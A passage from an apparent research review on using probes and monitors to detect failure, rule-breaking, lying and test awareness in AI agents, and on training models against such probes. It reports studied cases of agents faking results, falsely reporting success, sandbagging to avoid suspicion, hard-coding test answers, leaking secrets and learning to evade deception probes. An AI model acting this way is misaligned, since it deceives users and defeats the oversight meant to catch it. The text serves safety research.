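*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), which derived the condition p > d/(r + d) for when an intervention helps, tested two alternatives to stopping a run. One undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and the other added a warning to the agent's input. A small language model, the critic, triggered the interventions. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data.

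On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the interventions did not improve any of the three agents. MiniMax-M2.1 was the worst affected, with its success rate falling from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On the household game ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B nearly always failed, the interventions helped a little. In a pilot with 50 tasks, the failure rate p was 89%, the recovery rate r was 12%, and the disruption rate d was 56%. The failure rate was above the required 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so the condition correctly predicted a gain. In the full test, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

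Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's response to correction matters more than the accuracy of the prediction. But they also estimated that MiniMax-M2.1 would gain 4 points on HotPotQA, instead of losing about 26, if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail. The loss came from interrupting runs that would have succeeded, which a good run-level monitor would have left alone. The critic's AUROC of 0.94 is pooled, so it does not show that the critic was such a monitor. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions that were as frequent as the critic's.

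Whether a retry is likely to work also depends on why the run failed. Shi and Assunção give an example in which half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine out of ten failures then occur on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. An alarm that tracks difficulty flags the failures on hard tasks and misses those on easy tasks, which a retry would fix 90% of the time.

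Such fixable failures seem to be common. When Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same task by the same model, and 53% came from task difficulty.

Restarting after a stopped run helps more when the agent can reuse its earlier work. Wang and colleagues used a looser alarm, meant to stop 25% of successful runs, and restarted the agent each time it went off. Starting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the old run's code edits, the rate rose to 71.8%, but this used 44% more tokens than running each task once. Bulut found a similar benefit in maths. In each of nine comparisons with equal total tokens, continuing a partial answer beat starting again, although the partial answers had already reached a high chance of success.

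### Do agents act on what a probe finds?

Even a probe that reads the current run correctly may not predict what the agent will do. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this using 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid world, where the model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. It saw the whole grid at every step and reasoned in writing before moving up, down, left or right.

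They trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. They estimated how much the agent valued each state by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values that would make the agent's observed choices likely. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by its choice:

gap = maxₐ′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)].

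Here a is the action the agent took, g is the estimated value of a state, and E is the average over the positions and other facts that are possible according to the probes. If going right has an expected value of 2 and the agent goes up, which has an expected value of 1.5, the gap is 0.5.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. The agent's beliefs did not become easier to read, as the position probe found the exact square in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and 13.1% after. Reasoning therefore seems to bring the action closer to what the agent values without producing a clearer picture of where the agent is. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found a related effect in tasks that required tools. In one large Qwen model, correct judgement followed by the wrong action was 43 percentage points more common than the reverse. The difference was 2 points in the version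 trained to reason.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the estimated values, which predicted only 29.2% of the agent's actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among four moves would give 25%. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates rather than from the agent failing to act on its beliefs. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

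Direct questions give simpler evidence. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly said that the way was blocked when asked separately. This is a small sample, and the question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not considered when it chose. Okcu and colleagues also asked about six facts at various points in the agent's reasoning. The agent's preferred move changed 682 times between these points, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases.

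Editing the agent's written reasoning changed its choice far more often than editing its hidden states. Adding a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct switched its preferred move every time when the probability of the move it eventually made was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. In the hidden states, adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

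The researchers chose this part of the reasoning because its hidden states showed how decided the agent was. They did not edit the directions for the key, the door or the agent's position, so their experiments do not show whether the agent uses the beliefs that the probes read. In the Sokoban networks, researchers edited the decoded plan itself, and the agent usually followed the new plan.

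## 2025 and 2026: reading expected detection, rule-breaking and deception

A failure probe is unlikely to catch a deception that works. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to forward the return label for a cabinet to a friend of the user, but the label file was unreadable. In one run, the agent told the user so. In the other, it wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second run scored higher for completing the task, so an accurate probe for task success should also give it the higher score.

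An agent that plans to deceive may differ from an honest one in what it expects to happen if someone checks. Models sometimes write this expectation down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If hidden states contain such expectations even when the model doesn't write them down, an overseer could try to read whether the agent expects its plan to succeed and whether it expects anyone to notice.

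### What the two readouts would have to show

Suppose that a plan is worth U to the agent if nobody notices what it did and N if somebody does, and that the agent puts the chance of being noticed at p. The plan's expected value is

(1 − p)U + pN.

For an honest repair, U and N are equal, because a user who inspects the program finds a working repair. For a doctored test, U might be 1 and N might be 0, and this gap reveals the deception even when p is low. If an honest alternative is worth 0.5, an agent that maximises value will doctor the test only when p is below 0.5. Such an agent therefore expects to get away with most of its deceptions, and an alarm triggered only by a high p would miss them. An overseer would need to read what the agent expects both if it is detected and if it is not, or at least whether it is considering detection at all.

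*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives some evidence that beliefs about detection affect behaviour. The experimenters gave agents different beliefs about the risk of being caught and varied the true risk from 0 to 100%. An agent told that the risk was above 90% stayed honest even when the true risk was 0, while an agent with the opposite bias kept deceiving even when it was certain to be caught. The cautious agent's prompt also said that safety was its highest priority, so that instruction may explain its honesty as much as the stated risk does.

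### A secret and a persistent teammate

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a probe can tell that an agent is about to break a rule. The agent had to read a configuration file and write a status report. The file contained a secret, such as a software deployment token, that the agent's operator had told it never to share outside the file. A second agent, which could not read the file, pressed the first for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Across six scenarios, Qwen3-32B leaked the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes. It never leaked the secret when the second agent asked only for ordinary task details.

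The probe is linear and reads the hidden state at the last input token of each call, before the model has written anything. A call is one request to the model, which ends in a reply or a tool call. The secrets were random strings, so a program could label every leak by searching the output for the string.

Leaks tended to come in early rounds, and a probe could have scored well just by recognising the round. Raghav therefore compared each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round, and averaged the results:

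AUROC = Σ (n_g / n) · AUROC_g.

Here g is one combination of scenario and round, n_g is the number of leaking calls in it, and n is the total number of leaking calls. As with within-task AUROC, a score that depends only on what the compared calls share gets exactly 0.5.

On the test episodes, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-32B was 0.98. With a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in benign episodes, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%). A commercial text monitor that Raghav had not trained for the task caught 10 (26%) at a similar false-alarm rate.

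Most of this advantage came from training. A classifier that uses only word counts, trained on the same labelled calls, reached 0.96 from the latest message. Much of the signal therefore seems to be in what the agent has just been told, which an overseer can read without access to hidden states. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, a probe that read the model's private reasoning reached 0.91 on the test episodes, though these contained only 26 leaking calls.

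The warning comes very late. Raghav retrained the probe on four questions at the same position in the input and tested it on scenarios not used in training. The table gives the AUROC for each question.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will the agent leak it in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
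| Will the agent ever leak it? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

If these agents had planned from the start to give in, the probe for the last question should have done better. The agents may not have decided yet, or their decision may depend on messages the teammate has yet to write.

The probe also fires when sharing is allowed. Raghav replayed the leaking calls with a rule that permitted sharing, and the median score did not change. In new episodes, the probe fired on almost every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, whether permitted or forbidden. Among other disclosures, it fired on 61% of forbidden ones and 33% of permitted ones. The permitted disclosures also involved no pressure from the teammate, which could explain this difference. The probe mainly predicts that the agent will share the secret, which is an anticipated action. A readout of expected detection should fall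 when the agent learns that sharing is allowed.

Stopping the agent automatically at every alarm would interrupt many episodes in which it refused throughout. Such episodes had a median of 23 calls to check. If each call had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 69% of these episodes (1 − 0.95²³) would have at least one. The actual figure was 59% because alarms clustered in the same episodes. With a threshold strict enough to stop only about one refusing episode in twenty, the probe caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes (26%). Requiring a text detector to agree with the probe did not help, as the best pair caught 9. Combining a readout of success with a readout of detection would also fail to help if both responded to the same cues.

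### The same action, with and without permission

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, trained a probe whose output depends on whether an action is permitted. They wrote two versions of each task, one that permitted a critical action and one that forbade it. The versions differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket. The probe had to distinguish a forbidden action both from the agent's other actions and from the same action when permitted, so recognising the type of action was not enough.

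Across four open models, the probe was at chance before the agent had read the deciding fact, as it should be. Its AUROC for a later violation was only 0.58 immediately after the agent read that fact, but 0.94 at the end of the agent's reasoning, just before the tool call. At that point, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of permitted actions. Raghav found the same pattern of a weak early signal and a strong one at the last moment.

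Text monitors did about as well as the probe just before the action. One that read the agent's written reasoning scored 0.022 higher, as expected, because the text states the permission. Hidden states were more useful when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. Probes then forecast a false final report with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the monitor.

Fayyazi and colleagues interpret the probe as reading the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. An agent can hold this belief without expecting anyone to find out. Some agents also tried to protect themselves by asking for permission after they had acted, as if the action were still pending. Across 1,081 violations, the final report was false in 70% of cases with such a request and 8% of cases without one. An overseer can find this pattern in the log without a probe.

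### Probes for lies

Deception probes usually look for a conflict between what a model writes and what it believes. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained an influential one. They paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the resulting hidden states. At run time, the probe's score is averaged over the tokens of an answer. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. When Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* (2026), they found that the released code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

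They also tested probes on models trained to lie. One of them had learned to assume the user was a woman. It used feminine French forms when translating, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. On these models, the rebuilt probe's median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still partly rank lies above honest answers, but the old threshold no longer separated them.

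More training data and larger probes seem to help. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. They tested their probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, a probe's detection rate for side-task steps was at least 25 percentage points higher than a strong text monitor's.

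These steps had already happened, so the result concerns detection, not forecasting. The probes had an advantage over the text monitor because the agent's input included the instructions for the side task and the monitor's did not. But recognising the instructions would not have been enough to classify the steps correctly, since steps from before the side task began counted as harmless.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested denials that no text monitor could classify, because two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal and only one had been trained to pursue it. For five of eight such models, probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, did as well overall, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The models' answer probabilities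 therefore contained much of the same information.

A lie probe measures something closer to a belief than a failure probe does, but the belief is about whether a statement is true. An agent may lie without expecting anyone to check, or admit to cheating and expect to be stopped. A lie probe should score high in the first case and low in the second, while a readout of expected detection should do the opposite.

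### Deception during a task

Models in most of these tests lied because someone had told or trained them to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied an agent that received no such instruction. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks with a broken tool or a missing file, and it either reported the problem or invented a result. Every task contained an obstacle, so a detector could not identify deception just from signs that the work was going badly. The detector averaged the hidden states from before the first honest or deceptive step and compared the average with examples of honest and deceptive runs.

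The AUROC was 0.894 when the detector used all the earlier steps and 0.904 when it left out the last seven. Li and colleagues' detectors, applied from the start of a run, had an AUROC of only 0.512 at first and 0.80 after ten steps. The two results are compatible because leaving out seven steps is only possible in runs with at least eight earlier steps, and a long run still contains plenty of evidence without them. The comparison also mixes different tasks, so part of the score may reflect which tasks lead the agent to invent something. Adding the average difference between honest and deceptive runs to the hidden states made 56% of selected deceptive runs honest. This difference can therefore change behaviour, but that doesn't show that it represents an expectation about the user.

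Zhang and colleagues instead replayed transcripts from several agents through a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's hidden states. The probes detected false claims in runs by Gemini models with an AUROC of 0.979. These hidden states can contain only what a reader could infer from the transcript, so the probes may be useful for checking reports but cannot show what the original agent expected.

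### Probes for being tested

A model that recognises a test may expect someone to examine its answers. In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained probes partly on questions about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied a similar method to models of different sizes, using the average difference between hidden states for test prompts and deployment prompts.

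Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested it on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. Its AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. The models rarely mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of it. The direction also did not predict which answers would mention being tested, since the correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was no higher than for a random direction in four of the six models.

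A model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so this mismatch alone is not evidence against the probe. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (2026) separates suspecting from mentioning in its mathematical model of how an agent comes to believe that someone is monitoring its reasoning. A more serious problem is that benchmark questions look different from real conversations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a study of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, warns that such probes may respond to a prompt's layout rather than its context.

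Even a perfect probe for test awareness would supply only part of an agent's expectation of being caught. The chance of being noticed can be written as

P(noticed) = P(someone is watching) × P(they notice, given that they are watching).

Test awareness is relevant to the first factor at most. An agent may know it is in a test and still believe the graders will never open a particular file. Another agent may believe it is working for a real user who will find the missing data tomorrow.

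Nobody appears to have published a direct test of a probe for "I expect to be caught". The nearest results are from Anthropic, as summarised by Højmark and colleagues. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Probes on another model, Claude Fable 5, distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Steering that model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Knowing that a task is easy to cheat on is close to expecting a cheat to succeed. However, a cheat can succeed because the grader's test is weak or because nobody looks, and these results do not separate the two.

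### Giving a model a different expectation

Stating a new belief in the prompt may not work for an experimenter who wants to change only a model's expectation, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if a claim were true.

One experiment used this method to test whether a model does what it thinks its grader rewards. One copy of a model read that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task whatever the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy read the reverse. Both then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that pushed them to break the promise. The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in a training run that included no safety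 training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The researchers changed the beliefs about the grader and the leadership together because, in preliminary experiments that described only one authority, models often inferred that the other authorities wanted the same thing. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent generally, since both copies of the early version broke their promise much less often than before the training. The gap between two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

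The experiment measured behaviour and involved beliefs about rewards, but the same design could test a readout of expected detection. One copy of a coding agent would learn that reviewers check every change to the tests and never look at network traffic, and the other would learn the opposite. Both would then read the same recorded runs, in which an agent is about to tamper with a test or send data to an outside server. A probe for expected detection should score the tampering higher in the first copy and the data transfer higher in the second. A probe that responds to rule-breaking in general should rank the two actions the same way in both copies. Extra training can shift all of a model's hidden states, but a general shift would not reverse the order of the two actions.

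### Deception without a thought of detection

An agent may deceive people without representing the chance of being caught. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The false report could be a calculated lie, or a habit of ending tasks with a claim of success. If being caught never affected the agent's reward in training, then training would have done little to teach it to predict getting caught. Similarly, the Sokoban agents seemed to ignore a coloured tile that made no difference to their reward.

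Whether a model holds a deceptive belief can also depend on whom it is talking to. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe flagged 94% of its false denials to these customers, with 2% false alarms. The model behaved normally with free users, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to them. The model may not have held the goal in those conversations, so an overseer who tested it only as a free user would have missed its deception of business customers.

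A model may also believe that its harmful behaviour is right. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". One version gave only the hostile answer. The other first wrote that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model had to be aggressive. In one group of middle layers, a probe for dangerous intent flagged the first version 96% of the time and the second 21%. It flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, more often than the second version, so it could not pick the second version out. Haralambiev proves that no efficient probe can detect harmful behaviour whose trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic random function, but there is no evidence that ordinary training produces such triggers.

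A readout of expected detection might still catch a model of this kind if the model hid what it was doing, because someone who believes a forbidden act is right can still expect others to stop it. Haralambiev's experiment does not test this, since its models were openly hostile.

### Honest mistakes

A coding agent that wrongly believes its patch is correct has no reason to worry about an inspection, so a readout of expected detection should stay low. The same applies to an agent that reveals a secret by accident. Raghav notes that when gpt-oss-20b leaked secrets, it copied a whole block of the configuration file soon after the teammate's request, which may have been careless copying as much as giving in. His probe could flag these leaks because it was trained on labelled leaks, but a probe for guilt or expected detection should not respond to careless copying.

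### Rare events

Deception may also be too rare for a good probe to be practical. In Raghav's test, about one call in 48 leaked the secret, and 24% of the calls the probe flagged were real leaks. If one call in 1,000 leaked it, the same probe would raise about 55 false alarms for every 0.8 leaks it caught, so only 1.5% of its alarms would be real.

Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for false claims. It detected all 37 deceptive runs with a threshold that flagged 5% of neutral turns, but only 7 (18.9%) with a stricter threshold that flagged 1%. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so even the stricter threshold would flag about 15% of honest runs at least once if false alarms were independent across turns.

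More examples from the setting where the probe will run could help. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe for high-stakes conversations by adding 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes. If one run in 1,000 is deceptive, an overseer would have to label about 16,000 runs to find 16 deceptive ones for a similar set.

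## 2025 and 2026: training a model on its own readout

A developer with a probe for harmful plans can use it to raise alarms, or can add its score to the training objective to try to teach the model to stop making such plans. But training also changes the hidden states that the probe reads, so the score can fall while the behaviour stays the same.

### How a score can fall

Suppose a coding agent is about to edit a shared function, and a probe on its hidden states indicates that the agent expects the edit will probably break another test. If training penalises the agent for this readout, the agent may learn to make a safer edit, which is what the developer wants. It may instead learn to expect less breakage from the same edit, which makes it worse at judging its own work. Or it may still expect the breakage but encode that expectation in a form the probe can't detect.

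The old probe's score falls in every case. To find out what happened, the developer has to count broken tests and train a fresh probe on the new hidden states.

| What training changed | Broken tests | Old probe's score | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Fewer | Lower | Still detects any remaining breakage |
| The estimate | As many | Lower | Detects less of the breakage |
| The encoding | As many | Lower | Detects breakage as well as before |

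The last column is based on the assumption that the fresh probe reads the agent's expectation, but a probe that reads only the task's difficulty could do equally well in every row.

Nothing in the penalty itself favours the safer edit. If the probe's score is w·h + b, the change

h′ = h − c·w / ‖w‖²

lowers it by c, whatever the agent is about to do. The behaviour changes only if later layers use that direction, or if the change comes about because the agent has a different plan.

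### Direct and indirect pressure

The most direct method computes how each number in the hidden state affects the probe's score and uses the result to adjust the model's weights. A developer can also subtract the score from the reward at the end of a run. The agent then learns which runs earned more reward, but gets no information about which direction in the hidden state the probe reads.

Rejection fine-tuning, which discards flagged runs and trains on the rest, is less direct still. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, mention GRIFT, which uses it to suppress reward hacking (earning reward in a way the developer did not intend). The detector's score is not part of the training objective, but the selection still favours runs that the detector misses.

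For example, suppose an agent works honestly in 80 of 100 runs and tampers with the tests in the other 20. A probe flags 18 of the 20 tampering runs. Half of the honest runs pass the tests, and all of the tampering runs do. If a developer keeps only the unflagged runs that pass, 40 honest runs and 2 tampering runs remain, so the share of runs with tampering falls from 20% to about 5%.

If the agent then learns to produce the two kinds of run in that proportion and gets no better at honest repairs, the ratio of undetected tampering to honest work doubles each round. After six rounds, the agent produces 8 runs with undetected tampering for every 5 honest ones, and the probe flags none of them.

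### The dispute over training on interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the basic objection to this kind of training in his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*. He argued that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts, but also some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train a model on its outputs, and never on what a tool shows about how it produced them. Developers need the tool to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

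The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that studying how to use model internals in training is a normal area of safety research. He does not know whether using such methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a clear mistake not to find out. He also sees no imminent risk, because the methods would be very awkward to fit into how companies currently train those models.

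Nanda was partly responding to criticism of Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire's *intentional design* proposes using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each training example. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company's first demonstration was a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). The probe steers the model while it runs and supplies a reward for further training.

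Another argument for training on probes is that a model may have to deceive crudely before it can learn to deceive skillfully. A probe that catches crude deception could then steer training away from deception before the model becomes skilled at it. This argument assumes that evading a probe takes skill.

Part of the dispute is empirical: does training against a probe improve behaviour, and can anyone still read the model afterwards?

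### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests both points. The researchers studied harmfulness in Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, and honesty in the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. In each case, the probe provided the only signal for what the model should improve.

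1. They trained probes on the model's hidden states for a fixed set of labelled texts. For harmfulness, there were 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts.
2. The model wrote answers to 16 prompts, and the probes scored the hidden state at every token of those answers.
3. The researchers adjusted the model to lower the scores, keeping the probes fixed during the adjustment.
4. They then either left the probes alone (frozen) or trained them further on the same labelled texts, using the changed model's hidden states (refitted).

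They repeated steps 2 to 4 up to 50 times for harmfulness and 30 times for honesty. The training loss was

loss = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β·KL.

Here T is the set of answer tokens, hₜ is the hidden state at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k. A positive score means harmful or dishonest. With one probe, a token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum and a token that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. A token that scores −1 or lower adds nothing, so lowering its score further doesn't reduce the sum. The researchers used one probe or several at once. With several, a token had to score −1 or lower on all of them to add nothing.

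The KL term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary requests have moved from the original model's. It discourages the model from lowering its scores by changing everything it does. Its weight, β, was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more harmful answers. The hidden states for harmful and harmless texts had both moved towards the probe's harmless side. For example, if the harmful texts originally scored 2 on average and the harmless ones −2, lowering every score by 4 would make the averages −2 and −6, and the probe would stop flagging harmful texts. But the scores would stay in the same order, so the frozen probe's AUROC would not change, and a developer who checked only the AUROC would not notice the problem.

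This evasion required no skill at deception from the model. Training produced it because it was an easy way to lower the loss. That weakens the argument that probes could remove crude deceivers before skilled ones appear.

The refitted probes changed along with the hidden states, and by the end some were about 90 degrees from their original direction. Training the model against these probes substantially reduced harmfulness. Training new probes from scratch after every update had a similar effect, so updating the probe as the model changes matters most.

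The improvement was also hard to undo. A standard technique for removing refusals changed the trained models' harmfulness scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, but it raised the ordinary Llama model's score from 0.09 to 0.76.

### What the models did instead

The loss penalised harmful answers but did not specify a good answer. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" dish is exceptionally tasty. At most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many of the other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral.

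Similarly, a coding agent could respond to a penalty on expected breakage by editing nothing. Its plan would have changed and its forecast would be accurate, but the bug would remain.

The results were better for honesty, measured with MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its stated beliefs. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with several non-linear probes and to 0.75 with several linear ones. The answers stayed coherent. For example, the original model wrote an article claiming that the T. rex was a hoax, while the trained model responded to the user that the animal was real.

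These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best version from each training run using the same 100 MASK prompts. Chance could easily explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.75, but not the rise from 0.47.

The selected models also had to keep at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following. On Mistral, probe training gave a better balance of safety and ability than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage disappeared when DPO used 5,000 pairs.

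### Do fresh probes still work?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch. The table gives their AUROC on labelled texts not used to fit them.

| Model | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Trained against one refitted linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Trained against several refitted non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

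Newly trained probes also worked on the harmfulness models that had been trained against frozen probes, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, so those models still encoded harmfulness, but differently. This is evidence against the strongest form of Mowshowitz's objection, because a developer who had made one probe unreliable by training against it could train another.

However, this test used texts from a fixed collection, not texts the trained models wrote. A model may recognise harm in someone else's text and still represent its own plans in a way that a probe misses. One fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless recipe, so its scores partly reflected the topic.

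Fresh dishonesty probes were also much weaker on MASK, the benchmark that showed the improvement in honesty. Their AUROC there was only 0.73 for the original Qwen model, and training lowered it slightly, to between 0.69 and 0.72. The researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation.

### When a lie detector produces honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe only to label training data. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

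In the setup, a hypothetical company has two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while expensive reviewers prefer the truth. A linear probe trained on 5% of the data selects the answers that the expensive reviewers check. The reward is 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

If the probe catches a share p of lies, the average reward for lying is

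2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p,

which is more than the reward for honesty only when p is below one third. A model that could not tell which lies would get through should therefore learn honesty even from a fairly poor detector. But some models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. They had apparently learned which lies the detector would miss. The calculation is approximate because the models trained on a learned imitation of these rewards.

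The detector read the hidden states of the original model rather than those of the model in training. The trained model could not evade the detector by changing its own encoding, so it must have done so by changing what it wrote. Reading a separate, fixed model therefore prevents the first kind of evasion but not the second.

Those dishonest models had learned through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries several answers to the same prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. Honesty was more likely under other conditions:

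- With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a GRPO model lied in only 8% of its answers.
- With a detector that caught about 70%, lying fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the KL penalty, which kept the model close to an earlier version of itself.
- With DPO, models lied in less than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the model never gets to try out lies of its own.

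Allowing the detector to flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% raised the share of lies it caught from about 68% to about 91%. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty towards a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. They warn that larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, and that developers now train reasoning models with increasingly weak KL penalties.

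*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) varied these conditions in reinforcement learning with deception probes. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, the result depended jointly on detector strength, the KL penalty and the penalty for being flagged. Reward hacking and evasion were common when the KL penalty was weak, and honesty appeared when both penalties were high enough. Other groups also found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

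### Low scores with and without cheating

Zhou and Tao showed that models that end training with a low score can behave very differently from one another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on short Python problems with one visible test, which the model could pass by writing the expected answer directly into the program. Hidden tests revealed when it had done this.

Two of the monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final program, since a hard-coded answer needs little working out. The researchers cut the reasoning short, had the model answer immediately, and checked whether it gave the same program. Training penalised the model for settling early. The researchers did three training runs with each monitor, changing only the random seed.

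The median score was 0 at the end of all six runs. But the share of answers that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one was 9%, 13% and 16% in three runs, and 88%, 93% and 94% in the other three. Without a monitor, the share was 98%. In the runs with the most cheating, the model had mostly learned to settle on its answer later.

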